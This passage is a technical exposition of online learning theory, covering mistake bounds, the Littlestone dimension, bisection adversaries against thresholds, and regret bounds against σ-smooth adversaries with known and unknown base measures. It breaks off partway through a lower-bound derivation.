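# Mistake bounds against smoothed and otherwise restricted adversaries

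## Mistake bounds and why thresholds on the line have none

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies learners with no separate training phase. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner labels each one and receives the correct answer before the next arrives. A mistake bound is a limit on the learner's total number of errors that holds however many inputs arrive and whoever chooses them. Some sets of rules have a small mistake bound, but cut-off points on a line have none, even though they are among the simplest rules.

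*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gave the study of mistake bounds its standard form. Littlestone was mainly interested in learners that face many irrelevant features, but the opening part of the paper is general, and most later work starts from it.

### The game, round by round

Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary presents an input.
2. The learner predicts its label, yes or no.
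3. The learner receives the correct label.
4. The learner updates its rule.

"Adversary" is a technical term for whoever or whatever chooses the inputs, such as an attacker, a customer or the weather. A mistake bound has to hold against all of them, so we prove it for the inputs that cause the most mistakes.

The learner starts with a set of candidate rules, the hypothesis class. One of them, the target, gives the correct labels. Data are realizable when some rule in the class agrees with all their labels, and the data in this section are realizable unless stated otherwise. The rules that agree with every label seen so far form the version space, which each new label either shrinks or leaves unchanged.

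Suppose a mail filter gives every message a suspicion score from 1 to 1,000 and blocks all messages that score at or above some cut-off. The filter isn't given the right cut-off. A rule of this form is called a threshold. It labels every number on one side of the cut-off "yes" (here, the cut-off itself and everything above it) and the rest "no".

An oblivious adversary fixes its choices before play begins, while an adaptive adversary reacts to what the learner has done. The two are equally strong against a deterministic learner, because an oblivious adversary that knows the learner's program can run it in advance and write down the whole damaging sequence. The difference matters when the learner makes random choices. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) explain in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* that it also matters when the adversary has to draw its inputs at random.

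Without realizable data, no finite mistake bound can hold, because an adversary could present one input forever and label it by coin toss, making every learner wrong about half the time. Theorists instead count regret, which is the learner's errors minus those of the best single rule in the class. *Agnostic Online Learning* (Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, 2009) shows that with N rules and T rounds, a learner that randomizes its predictions can keep its expected regret below √(½ T ln N). For 1,000 cut-offs and 10,000 messages, the bound is about 186 more errors than the best cut-off makes. The adversary must settle each label without seeing the learner's coin toss. Otherwise the bound fails even for two rules, as Thomas Cover noted in 1965. If the class holds only "always yes" and "always no", an adversary that contradicts every prediction makes the learner wrong T times, while the better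 rule is wrong at most T/2 times. On realizable data the best rule never errs, so regret equals the number of mistakes.

### Halving

For a finite class of n rules, the halving algorithm makes at most log₂ n mistakes. It keeps the whole version space and predicts whatever the majority of the rules in it predict. A mistake means that the majority was wrong, so it eliminates at least half of those rules, and at most n/2^k remain after k mistakes. The target is never eliminated, so n/2^k ≥ 1, which gives k ≤ log₂ n.

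The filter has 1,000 possible cut-offs, and log₂ 1,000 is about 9.97, so it makes at most 9 mistakes. In the worst run, the version space shrinks from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125, 62, 31, 15, 7, 3 and finally 1. The bound is the same however long the mail keeps coming, but it does not limit when the mistakes occur. The ninth may come in round nine or in round nine million because, as Littlestone points out, an adversary can repeat one input as often as it likes before moving to one the learner has yet to settle.

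The number of rules in a class is a crude measure of how hard it is to learn. Suppose a class has 1,024 rules, each of which labels exactly one of 1,024 points "yes". Halving guarantees at most 10 mistakes, but a learner that predicts "no" until its first correction makes at most one. Littlestone also built a class of nine rules on eight points where halving can make three mistakes and another method never makes more than two. Infinite classes can have small mistake bounds too, so knowing that a class is infinite does not tell us whether it has a finite bound.

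### The bisection argument

Now let the cut-off be any real number between 0 and 1. The following adversary defeats every proposed mistake bound.

The adversary keeps track of the interval of cut-offs that fit all the answers so far, which starts as everything between 0 and 1. In each round it presents the midpoint m of that interval, waits for the learner's prediction and declares it wrong. If the learner said yes, the correct answer is no, so the cut-off lies above m and the upper half of the interval remains. If the learner said no, the correct answer is yes, so the cut-off lies at or below m and the lower half remains. An interval is left in both cases, so the adversary can do the same in the next round.

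After T rounds the learner has made T mistakes and the surviving interval has length 2^−T. Any cut-off inside it agrees with all T correct answers, so the data are realizable. Since T can be arbitrarily large, there is no finite mistake bound. For example, suppose a learner says yes at 1/2, no at 3/4 and yes at 5/8, and is wrong each time. A cut-off of 0.7 fits all three corrections.

Against a deterministic learner, the adversary gains nothing by choosing the correct answers during the game, since it could have simulated the game, picked a cut-off from the last interval and fixed it before round one. Randomized predictions reduce the expected number of mistakes by at most a factor of two. An oblivious adversary can toss a coin for each correct answer in advance and present the midpoints that follow from those answers, so each prediction is wrong with probability one half. Ben-David and colleagues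 use this averaging argument for general classes.

In an infinite game, the adversary must be slightly more careful. Lu (2023), in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, points out that plain midpoints can fail in the limit. Suppose the correct answer is no at 1/2 and then yes at 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on. Any finite number of these answers fit some cut-off, but no cut-off fits them all, because it would have to be above 1/2 and also no higher than any term of a sequence that converges to 1/2. Lu therefore trims the surviving interval at both ends before asking about its middle. The intervals then close in on a point that the adversary never presents. A cut-off at that point fits every answer, yet the learner is wrong in every round. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, start from the result that an adversary can force infinitely many mistakes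 on any learner even though a threshold explains all the data.

### The tree behind the argument, and two dimensions

The drawing shows the adversary's plan for three rounds. Each fraction is an input, each branch is a correct answer, and each entry in the bottom row is a cut-off that agrees with every answer on the path to it.

```
                        1/2
               yes /           \ no
             1/4                   3/4
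        yes /   \ no          yes /   \ no
        1/8       3/8         5/8       7/8
       /   \     /   \       /   \     /   \
     0.1   0.2 0.3   0.4   0.6   0.7 0.8   0.9
```

At each fork the adversary takes the branch that contradicts the learner, and it can do so at every level because every path agrees with some valid cut-off. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind in which every path agrees with some rule in the class. Thresholds on [0,1] have such trees of every depth, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

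An adversary with a tree of depth d can force d mistakes. Littlestone proved that it can force no more if the learner plays well, so the dimension equals the best possible mistake bound. For each new input, his learner splits the version space into the rules that output yes and the rules that output no, and predicts the answer whose group has the larger dimension. If the whole version space has dimension d, the two groups cannot both have dimension d, because placing the new input above their two trees would make a tree of depth d + 1. So at least one group has a smaller dimension, and when the learner errs, the group that survives has dimension below d. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, and the learner makes at most d mistakes.

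The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is defined using a fixed set of inputs instead of a tree. It is the size of the largest set that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because a single point can be labeled either yes or no, but with two points, no threshold labels the smaller one yes and the larger one no. The VC dimension of any class is at most its Littlestone dimension, which for a finite class is at most log₂ of the number of rules. The gap between the two dimensions can be arbitrarily large. In Littlestone's example, the class of thresholds with 2^n possible cut-offs has VC dimension 1, but a learner can be forced to make n mistakes.

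To be learnable, a class needs a finite VC dimension when inputs are drawn independently from one distribution, and a finite Littlestone dimension when an adversary can choose them without restriction. In *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning*, Blanchard and Kpotufe (2025) call classes with finite Littlestone dimension "somewhat contrived". Their example is the set of rules that output yes on at most k points, which has Littlestone dimension k.

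### Richer classes inherit the problem

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. An adversary that sets every feature but one to zero turns the classifier into a threshold on the remaining feature, and can then bisect. More generally, *On Computable Online Learning* (2023) notes that any class in which 2^n inputs and 2^n rules form a threshold pattern has Littlestone dimension at least n. Conversely, a class with infinite Littlestone dimension, and therefore no mistake bound, contains threshold patterns of every finite length. This follows from a theorem in mathematical logic by Saharon Shelah, which *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) restates for learning theory.

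Even small neural networks can lack a finite mistake bound. *Online Realizable Regression and Applications for ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the class of networks with one input, one output, two hidden neurons, and all weights and biases between −1 and 1 has infinite Littlestone dimension when used for classification. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (2025) gives finite mistake bounds for several families of one-layer networks but finds that the guarantee fails with two or more layers, even with few neurons. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) recovers a bound by assuming that inputs stay a minimum distance from every neuron's decision boundary.

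Computers store only finitely many numbers, so the classes used in practice are finite and halving applies to them. This gives a small bound for a single cut-off. The usual 64-bit format has fewer than 2^62 values between 0 and 1, and halving would find the right one with at most 61 mistakes. The bound is much less useful for large models. For a network with a billion weights of 16 bits each, the same calculation gives a bound of 16 billion mistakes, and to achieve it the learner would have to evaluate up to 2^(16 billion) rules before each prediction. The best possible bound may be far lower, but counting rules does not show it.

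### Three guarantees

A mistake bound is a single number that limits how many mistakes a learner makes on every target and every sequence of inputs. Two weaker guarantees are easy to confuse with it.

A learner can make finitely many mistakes in every game even when no single number bounds the mistakes across all games. This happens with thresholds whose cut-off is a positive whole number. Suppose the learner says no to everything until its first correction. If that correction comes at the input 1,000,000, the cut-off is one of the first million numbers, and halving makes at most 19 further mistakes. An adversary can raise this limit by forcing the first mistake at a larger number, but that number then bounds the mistakes that follow. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the general condition. If a class has no infinite tree, some learner makes only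 finitely many mistakes against any adversary; otherwise, an adversary can force a mistake in every round. Whole-number cut-offs have trees of every finite depth but no infinite tree, while real cut-offs have an infinite one. The finite total also holds for linear classifiers with positive weights when all the features are whole numbers.

A learner can also keep its total number of mistakes finite whenever someone can list the rules of the class, even if the list is infinite. The learner always predicts with the first rule on the list that agrees with everything seen so far. Each mistake eliminates the rule in use, which must come before the target because the target always agrees with the data. So if the target is in position m, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes. Fractions can be listed this way: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. If the cut-off is 3/4, which is seventh on the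 list, the learner makes at most six mistakes, but it may make millions if the cut-off is a more complicated fraction.

This second route requires the adversary to fix the target before play. Otherwise, a bisecting adversary can contradict the learner forever, because every interval contains fractions and so some fraction always fits the answers given so far. Lu proves that, with the target fixed in advance, a finite total of mistakes for each target is possible exactly when the class splits into a list of smaller classes, each with a finite Littlestone dimension. Real cut-offs do not split this way. Lu also cites a result of Changlong Wu and Narayana Santhanam that rules out a finite total for all real cut-offs even when the inputs are independent uniform draws from [0,1] and the learner knows it.

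With random inputs, a learner can still achieve an error rate that falls to zero. Bousquet and colleagues recall the classical result that after n independent random examples the best achievable chance of error, in the worst case over distributions, is of the order of the VC dimension divided by n. For real thresholds that means about 1/n, and they show that no learner can improve on this order for every distribution. Even with a falling error rate, the number of mistakes can grow without limit. If the chance of error in round t is exactly 1/t, the expected total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches about 14 after a million rounds and keeps growing. That may be excellent in practice, but it is not a mistake bound. Against the bisecting adversary, thresholds on [0,1] have none of the three guarantees, and even a randomized learner is wrong half the time, indefinitely.

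### Repair as a game

Developers who repair an AI system after each reported failure are playing something close to this game. The system's current behaviour is the learner's rule, and the behaviour the developers want is the target. A report supplies a counterexample, an input on which the two disagree, and the repair is the update. Users seldom report successes, but halving keeps its bound even if it updates only after mistakes, and Littlestone showed that a learner given only counterexamples can do about as well as one that sees every input.

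The comparison is less accurate in other respects. Nobody can list the rules a large language model might end up following, and reviewers may disagree about the correct label. A repair can also bring back an old fault, whereas a rule eliminated from a version space never returns.

In the bisection argument, a learner that always picks a cut-off from the surviving interval is within a millionth of the right one after 20 rounds, yet the adversary's next input still makes it err. So a long run of failures may come from a system that is nearly perfect on ordinary inputs, provided that whoever is looking for the failures can choose each input exactly. An adversary that had to draw its inputs from a spread-out distribution would almost never hit the narrow gap between the learner's cut-off and the right one.

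## Inputs drawn from a spread-out distribution the learner knows

The bisecting adversary has to hit an interval that halves in every round. By round 50 the interval is narrower than 10^−15, finer than almost any instrument can resolve. If the inputs carry even a little random noise, the adversary cannot keep hitting it. The learner then makes a number of mistakes on thresholds that grows with the logarithm of time. For every class with a finite VC dimension, the learner's error rate approaches that of the best rule. Neither guarantee sets a fixed limit on the total number of mistakes, and thresholds still have no mistake bound.

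### Noise on the adversary's input

The idea of combining worst-case choices with random noise comes from the study of algorithms. The simplex method, a standard procedure for finding the best plan under linear constraints, is fast in practice but takes exponential time on some contrived inputs. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this difference using an approach known as smoothed analysis. They showed that slightly perturbing any input at random makes the expected running time polynomial.

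Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, brought it to the game between learner and adversary. They trace the endless mistakes on thresholds to the infinite resolution of the adversary's inputs, and argue that no real opponent has such precision. In their version the adversary still picks a number between 0 and 1 and a label. Nature then adds a random amount, uniform between −γ/2 and γ/2, and the learner must label the sum. The noise leaves the label alone, and the data need not be realizable, so the measure of success is regret. Rakhlin and his co-authors prove that some learner keeps its expected regret over T rounds below

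2 + √(2T(4 ln T + ln(1/γ))).

For a million rounds and noise of width 0.001, this is about 11,150 more errors than the best cut-off makes, or 1.1% of the rounds.

The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into T³/γ equal bins, or 10^21 in this example. The noise spreads each input over 10^18 bins. Two inputs are most likely to share a bin if the adversary aims at the same point in every round, and even then the chance that any two of the million inputs do so is below one in a million. When no two inputs share a bin, a bin edge separates every pair of neighbouring inputs. Cut-offs at bin edges can therefore produce every labeling of the inputs that real-valued cut-offs can, so the infinite class is in effect finite.

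Rakhlin and colleagues then bound the regret by how well the best rule in this finite class can match a sequence of coin tosses. A single rule seldom beats chance by much more than √T, and the best of N rules seldom does so by much more than √(2T ln N). Their argument shows that a good learner exists without constructing one, but the learner can run a standard method for finite classes on the bin edges. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound of √(½ T ln N) for such methods, which gives an expected regret of about 4,900 here.

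The noise can be tiny because the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of bins. Reducing γ from 0.001 to 10^−100 raises the bound from 11,150 to about 23,900. But while the undecided interval is much wider than γ, the adversary can bisect it almost as if there were no noise, forcing roughly log₂(1/γ) mistakes. With noise of width 2^−T, it can keep bisecting for the whole game, and the bound is useless because it exceeds T. For any fixed width, however, the regret per round falls to zero as T grows.

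### The definition of σ-smoothness

In 2020 a more general condition replaced additive noise. Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2020), in *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning*, let the adversary choose a whole distribution in each round, from which nature draws the input. The restriction compares that distribution with a fixed reference distribution, the base measure, which they take to be uniform. Write μ(A) for the probability that the base measure gives to a set of inputs A. A distribution P is σ-smooth if

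P(A) ≤ μ(A)/σ for every set A.

The number σ lies between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the adversary must use the base measure itself, so the inputs are independent draws from it. As σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. If the base measure is uniform on [0,1] and σ = 0.001, the adversary can confine its input to any interval of width 0.001, but must then spread the probability evenly within that interval. An interval of width one millionth gets a probability of at most 0.001. Uniform noise of width γ corresponds to a σ of about γ.

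The condition does not restrict the labels. It also allows an adaptive adversary to choose each distribution after seeing all earlier inputs, labels and predictions, so successive inputs can depend strongly on one another. The adversary gives up only control over the final draw. Weaker conditions are enough for thresholds, but most of the theory uses this one.

How much a given σ restricts the adversary depends on the base measure. If the mail filter's base measure gives each of the 1,000 possible scores a probability of 0.001, an adversary with σ = 0.001 can choose any score with certainty, so smoothness does not improve the guarantee of halving. With many features, even modest noise gives a very small σ. *Efficient and Near-Optimal Smoothed Online Learning for Generalized Linear Functions* (Block and Simchowitz, 2022) considers an adversary that places a point in a d-dimensional ball of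 radius 1, after which noise moves the point at random within a distance ε. The result is σ-smooth with σ = ε^d. For ten features and ε = 0.1, σ is 10^−10. A bound that grows with ln(1/σ) is still useful at this value, but one that grows with 1/σ is not.

### Thresholds cost about log₂(T/σ) mistakes

Suppose the data are realizable, the target cut-off is fixed before play, and the learner knows the base measure. The inputs whose labels are not yet determined form an interval between the largest input labeled "no" and the smallest labeled "yes". The learner cuts this interval at its median, the point with half of the interval's base probability on each side. If the base measure is uniform, the median is the midpoint.

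Suppose the learner predicts yes for an input above its cut and the correct answer is no. The target then lies above that input, so only part of the upper half of the interval remains possible. Similarly, a mistaken no on an input below the cut leaves only part of the lower half. Each mistake at least halves the interval's base probability, and a correct prediction never increases it. After k mistakes, the remaining interval has a base probability of at most 2^−k.

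For the next mistake, the input must fall between the learner's cut and the target. That stretch lies within one half of the open interval, so its base probability is at most 2^−(k+1). By σ-smoothness, the adversary can raise this by a factor of at most 1/σ. After k mistakes, the chance of another is thus at most

2^−(k+1)/σ in each round.

To bound the total, choose any whole number K. The first K mistakes contribute at most K. Each round after them contributes at most 2^−(K+1)/σ, and there are at most T such rounds, so

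expected mistakes ≤ K + T · 2^−(K+1)/σ.

If K is log₂(T/σ) rounded up, the second term is at most one half, and the expected total is below log₂(T/σ) + 2.

With a million rounds and σ = 0.001, T/σ is a billion, its base-2 logarithm is 29.9, and K is 30. The second term is 0.47, so the learner makes fewer than 31 mistakes in expectation, compared with the million an adversary could force without smoothing.

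The logarithm is the sum of log₂(1/σ) ≈ 10 and log₂ T ≈ 20. The first term reflects the adversary's control over where its inputs land. While the open interval is wider than σ, the adversary can place its whole distribution inside the interval and bisect it with little interference. Once the interval is narrower than σ, the adversary can no longer guarantee that its input lands there, as Haghtalab and colleagues point out. The second term accounts for inputs that land in the interval by chance over many rounds, and it grows by one each time T doubles. Over a billion rounds instead of a million, the expected number of mistakes would still be below 41.

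The same reasoning shows that the learner makes more than K mistakes with probability at most T · 2^−(K+1)/σ. For K = 36, that is 0.7% over the million rounds. The bound log₂(T/σ) + 2 also covers a somewhat stronger adversary that chooses the label only after seeing the draw. Any input in the open interval can then produce a mistake, which doubles the chance of a mistake in each round and raises the second term to at most one.

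The learner needs to cut near the median. Consider a learner that predicts no for every input below the smallest one it has seen labeled yes. Its rule always agrees with the data. But if the correct answer is always yes, an adversary with σ = 0.001 can draw the first input from the top thousandth of the line, the second from the thousandth below, and so on, causing a mistake on each of the first 1,000 inputs. Block and Simchowitz prove that the same can happen with linear classifiers. A learner that picks an arbitrary rule from the version space cannot guarantee fewer than order 1/σ mistakes.

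The learner doesn't need to know the base measure exactly. Suppose it computes medians with a measure ν, and the true base measure gives no set more than C times its probability under ν. A distribution that is σ-smooth for the true measure is then (σ/C)-smooth for ν, so the mistake bound rises by log₂ C, or about ten mistakes when C is 1,000. A learner that knows nothing about the base measure needs a different method.

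### Linear classifiers

Block and Simchowitz derive the logarithmic rate for thresholds from a more general lemma, which applies whenever each mistake reduces, by a constant factor, the base probability of the inputs on which the learner can err. On the line this happens automatically, because the cut-offs that remain possible and the inputs that remain open form the same interval. With several features, the rules that remain possible instead form a region in the space of weights, and this region can be very small while its rules still disagree about most inputs. In an extreme case, the region is the set of weight vectors on the equator of a sphere, which has zero volume but contains, for every input, a rule whose boundary passes through that input.

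Their learner therefore fits the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region of remaining weights and predicts with its center. Each mistake reduces the volume of this ellipsoid to at most 8/9 of what it was, which keeps both the volume and the surface of the region under control. For linear classifiers with d features and a uniform base measure on the unit ball, the learner makes at most

136 d ln d + 34 ln(T/(σδ)) + 56

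mistakes with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten features, a million rounds, σ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that comes to about 4,050, and Block and Simchowitz did not try to make the constants small. They also prove that some realizable adversary forces every learner to make a number of mistakes of order d + log(T/σ). The dependence on time is therefore real and not a weakness of the method.

### The total still has no finite limit

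For thresholds, a direct calculation shows that the total number of mistakes grows without limit even in the mildest case, σ = 1. In this calculation, the target cut-off and all the inputs are drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1]. The learner knows how they are drawn and sees the correct label after each round.

In round t there are t + 1 random numbers, the t inputs so far and the cut-off, and every ordering of them is equally likely. The label of the newest input is undetermined only if no earlier input lies between that input and the cut-off, meaning the two are neighbours in the ordering. This happens with probability 2/(t + 1).

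When the label is open, the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere in the open interval, so the learner can do no better than to cut at the midpoint. If the input lies a fraction u of the way along the interval, the chance of error is the smaller of u and 1 − u. This averages one quarter over all positions. So the best possible learner errs in round t with probability 1/(2(t + 1)), and its expected total is

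½ (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1)) ≈ ½ ln T − 0.2.

That is about 6.7 mistakes in a million rounds and 10.2 in a billion. The total grows without limit, but takes about 10^87 rounds to reach 100. Since no learner beats this average, every learner's expected total exceeds any proposed limit for some cut-off and number of rounds. Wu and Santhanam's theorem is stronger because it also rules out a finite total that depends on the cut-off.

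The upper bound for σ = 1 is just under 21 mistakes in a million rounds, about three times the true average. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if each mistake only halved the open interval, while a mistake at a random position usually removes more than half.

The cautious learner also does well when the inputs are independent. If the correct answer is always yes, it errs only when an input is a record low, smaller than all earlier ones, which happens in round t with probability 1/t. The expected total is about 14 mistakes in a million rounds, as in the earlier example with that error rate, compared with at least 1,000 against the adversary that moves down the line. Good performance on independent data is therefore weak evidence of how a learner will do against a smooth adversary. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) uses the same count of record lows in a model where the feedback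 may repeat one of the learner's own earlier predictions instead of the true label.

Unavoidable mistakes accumulate faster in higher dimensions. *Self-Directed Linear Classification* (2023) considers linear classifiers in d dimensions with inputs drawn independently and uniformly from a sphere. After t labeled examples, every learner has an expected error of at least order d/t. Summing over T rounds gives at least order d log T expected mistakes.

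Guarantees under smoothing also concern only expectations and probabilities, whereas a mistake bound holds for every sequence of inputs. The random draws could, by luck, follow the bisecting sequence closely for the whole game.

### Every class with a finite VC dimension

The results so far for σ-smooth adversaries cover particular classes and realizable data. In their 2021 paper, Haghtalab and colleagues dropped both restrictions. For any class of VC dimension d, they give a learner whose expected regret against an adaptive σ-smooth adversary is at most of order

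√(T d ln(T/(dσ))) + d ln(T/(dσ)),

up to factors that grow even more slowly than a logarithm. For large T the first term dominates. Under smoothing, a finite VC dimension is therefore enough for the learner's error rate to approach that of the best rule, just as it is for independent data. The Littlestone dimension no longer decides the matter.

For thresholds with T = 1,000,000 and σ = 0.001, the first term is about 4,600 if we set the constants to one, compared with 31 mistakes in the realizable case. Most of the difference comes from the labels. When coin tosses label a single repeated input, the better of "always yes" and "always no" gets about 400 extra correct answers by luck over a million rounds, and no learner can anticipate that gain. Regret of order √T is therefore unavoidable without realizable data, however harmless the inputs are. The choice of inputs still determines whether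 the regret per round can vanish. Rakhlin and colleagues had already shown that if the inputs are independent draws from a known distribution, the regret is of the same order as in ordinary statistical learning, even when an adversary picks all the labels.

The learner in the 2021 paper starts from a finite set of stand-ins, chosen so that each rule in the class disagrees with some stand-in only on a region of base probability at most ε. For thresholds under a uniform base measure, evenly spaced cut-offs work. In general, (41/ε)^d stand-ins are enough. The learner then runs Hedge on the stand-ins. Hedge gives each one a weight, lowers the weights of those that err, and picks one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its regret against the best stand-in is of order √(T d ln(1/ε)).

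The rest of the regret comes from using stand-ins, and it depends on how many inputs fall where a rule and its stand-in disagree. For a single pair, the expected number is at most Tε/σ, because smoothness limits the probability that each input lands in that region to ε/σ. But regret compares the learner with the best rule in hindsight, and many inputs may happen to fall in that rule's region. The count therefore has to stay low for all pairs at once.

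Against an oblivious adversary the inputs are independent, so the classical theory of the VC dimension provides this. Its proof introduces a second sample and swaps individual inputs with their counterparts in that sample, one round at a time. The argument fails against an adaptive adversary, because its later distributions depend on the earlier inputs, and swapping one input changes those distributions too. In 2020 Haghtalab and colleagues instead bounded each rule between two others that agree on almost all inputs, and counted the pairs needed to cover the class. This works for linear classifiers and many other common classes, but some classes with a small VC dimension need infinitely many pairs.

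### The coupling argument

The 2021 proof uses a coupling instead of the sandwiches. A coupling is a way to generate two random sequences together so that each has the correct distribution on its own. Here the two sequences are the adversary's inputs and a large pool of independent draws from the base measure.

Suppose first that the adversary always picks a set S with a base probability of at least σ, and that nature draws the input from the base measure restricted to S. One round of the coupling then goes as follows:

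1. Draw k independent points from the base measure and add them to the pool.
2. If some of the new points lie in S, pick one of those at random as the input.
3. If none of them lies in S, draw the input from S separately.

The input has the right distribution in either case, because a point from the base measure that lands in S is distributed like a draw from S. The k points are independent of everything that happened before, including the adversary's choice of S. In the next round, the adversary may choose a new set that depends on the input in any way, and the procedure repeats with k fresh points. Every σ-smooth distribution is a mixture of distributions of this form, so the general case only adds a random choice of S at the start of the round.

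The coupling fails in a round if all k points miss S, which happens with probability at most (1 − σ)^k. For σ = 0.001 and k = 10,000, this is about 1 in 22,000. The proof takes k = 10 ln T/σ, which for the same σ and a million rounds is about 138,000 points per round. The chance of any failure in the whole game is then below 10^−54. If no round fails, all T inputs belong to a pool of independent points whose size is roughly T/σ times a logarithmic factor.

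The pool gives a bound on the count that caused the difficulty. Adding points never reduces the number in a given region, so the worst count over all regions of disagreement is no larger for the adversary's inputs than for the whole pool. The pool's points are independent, so the classical theory applies. If ε is of order dσ/T, up to logarithms, no region contains more than about d ln(T/(dσ)) points, which is the second term of the regret bound. Because the adversary can react, the pool is larger than T, but its size affects the final bound only through a logarithm.

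This pool of points exists only in the proof, so the learner never has to draw them and the adversary plays as it would without them. The argument requires a quantity that cannot decrease when points are added, such as the number of inputs in a region. It does not apply to a sum in which positive and negative terms cancel.

The lower bound comes from a class on which smoothing has no effect. With [0,1] divided into 1/σ intervals of width σ, the class contains only rules that give the same label to all points within an interval. The uniform distribution on any one interval is σ-smooth, so the adversary can choose which interval the input comes from. The position within the interval does not affect the label, so the adversary is effectively playing the unrestricted game on 1/σ points.

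With σ = 1/1,024 and threshold rules, the Littlestone dimension of that game is 10. To get a class of VC dimension d, Haghtalab and colleagues split the intervals into d groups and place a separate threshold in each. The Littlestone dimension is then of order d log(1/(dσ)), and the lower bound for unrestricted adversaries gives a regret of order √(T d log(1/(dσ))). This lower bound differs from the upper bound mainly in having 1/(dσ) instead of T/(dσ) inside the logarithm. An oblivious adversary can force this much regret, so a smooth adversary gains little from reacting to the learner.

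### The cost of computation

These guarantees do not account for running time. With ten features, a million rounds and σ = 0.001, the formula for the number of stand-ins gives about 10^96, far too many to keep weights for. In 2022, two groups independently looked for practical methods. Both assumed that the learner has a fast routine for finding the rule with the fewest errors on a given set of labeled examples, which is roughly what ordinary training does. In *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Han and colleagues, 2022), the learner calls this routine once per round, after adding a random number of invented examples to the real history. These examples, with inputs drawn from the base measure and random labels, keep the learner's rule from changing too abruptly when a real example arrives. The regret is of order √(T d σ^−1/2), so √(1/σ) replaces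 the logarithm.

*Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (Block, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) gives similar algorithms, with a worse dependence on σ, and extends the approach to rules that output numbers instead of yes or no. Both groups also proved that some loss is unavoidable. According to Block and colleagues, a learner that relies on such a routine, and must commit to a rule from the class before it sees the input, needs a running time of at least order √(1/σ) in general. For σ = 10^−10, as in the example with ten noisy features, √(1/σ) is 100,000, while ln(1/σ) is about 23.

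For linear classifiers, the ellipsoid method avoids this loss by running in polynomial time while keeping the logarithm, but only on realizable data. The two general methods of 2022 also need to draw samples from the base measure. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (Voitovych, Block and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement.

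## Inputs drawn from a spread-out distribution the learner does not know

With σ = 0.001, the median rule makes fewer than 31 mistakes in a million rounds, but the learner must know the base measure to find the median. When the base measure is unknown, the number of mistakes the adversary can force for thresholds grows with √T instead of log T. The error rate can still fall to zero, for thresholds and for every other class with a finite VC dimension.

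### Where the learner used the base measure

The median rule needs the base measure to place every cut. The general method for classes with a finite VC dimension needs it to choose the stand-ins, and the efficient methods of 2022 draw their invented examples from it. The coupling argument is only a step in a proof, so it remains valid when the learner knows nothing about the base measure.

In 2022 Block and colleagues considered the assumption mild, because the typical base measure is uniform on some set and easy to sample from. That is reasonable when the spread comes from noise added to a number between 0 and 1, but harder to defend for e-mails, photographs or prices, where nobody can write down a distribution that covers everything that may arrive. Blanchard (2024), in *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure*, also objects on theoretical grounds, since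 a learner trained on independent examples does not need to know their distribution. Voitovych and colleagues add that, by requiring this knowledge, a theory meant to relax independence has lost much of what made ordinary statistical learning attractive.

If the learner does not know the base measure, σ-smoothness means only that a suitable one exists and stays the same for the whole game. A region that receives all of the adversary's probability must have base probability of at least σ, so the adversary can still move to an entirely new region at most 1/σ times, or 1,000 times in the running example. However, the adversary may be able to choose exact points, because the base measure may consist of isolated points.

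### A base measure hidden on the bisection path

Blanchard uses this freedom to prove a lower bound. For every d there is a class of VC dimension d in which, whatever the learner does, some target and some σ-smooth adversary force an expected number of mistakes of at least

min( (1/12)√(dT(1 − σ)/σ), T/24 ).

The target labels every input, so the data are realizable. For d = 1 the class is the thresholds on [0,1], and for larger d each function has a cut-off in each of d separate intervals. Block, Rakhlin and Shetty (2024), in *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data*, had proved a bound similar to Blanchard's for one particular learner, and Blanchard reports that they extended it to all learners at about the same time.

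For thresholds, the adversary prepares by tossing N coins, which give the correct answers along a bisection of the interval. If the answers begin no, yes, no, no, the first five midpoints are 1/2, 3/4, 5/8, 11/16 and 23/32. Any cut-off inside the last surviving interval can serve as the target. The base measure gives probability σ to the input 0, which the target labels "no", and divides the remaining 1 − σ equally among the N midpoints. In each round, the adversary then does one of two things:

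- With probability q, it presents the next midpoint on the path.
- Otherwise, or once it has used all the midpoints, it presents 0, which the learner can always label correctly.

Each new midpoint bisects the interval of cut-offs that are still possible, and its correct answer is a coin toss that the learner has not seen, so any prediction there is wrong with probability one half. The learner may know the adversary's whole plan and can work out where the next midpoint will fall, but it cannot tell which half contains the target. At least one fixed sequence of answers, with its own fixed target and base measure, must cause at least as many mistakes as the average over the coin tosses, so the adversary never has to react to the learner's predictions.

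The square root comes from the smoothness condition. Each midpoint has base probability (1 − σ)/N, so the adversary may present it with probability at most (1 − σ)/(Nσ). More midpoints leave room for more mistakes, but the adversary must then present each one less often. In T rounds it gets through about qT of them, so it gains nothing by hiding many more than that. Setting N = qT and taking the largest permitted q gives

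q = √((1 − σ)/(σT)) and N = √(T(1 − σ)/σ).

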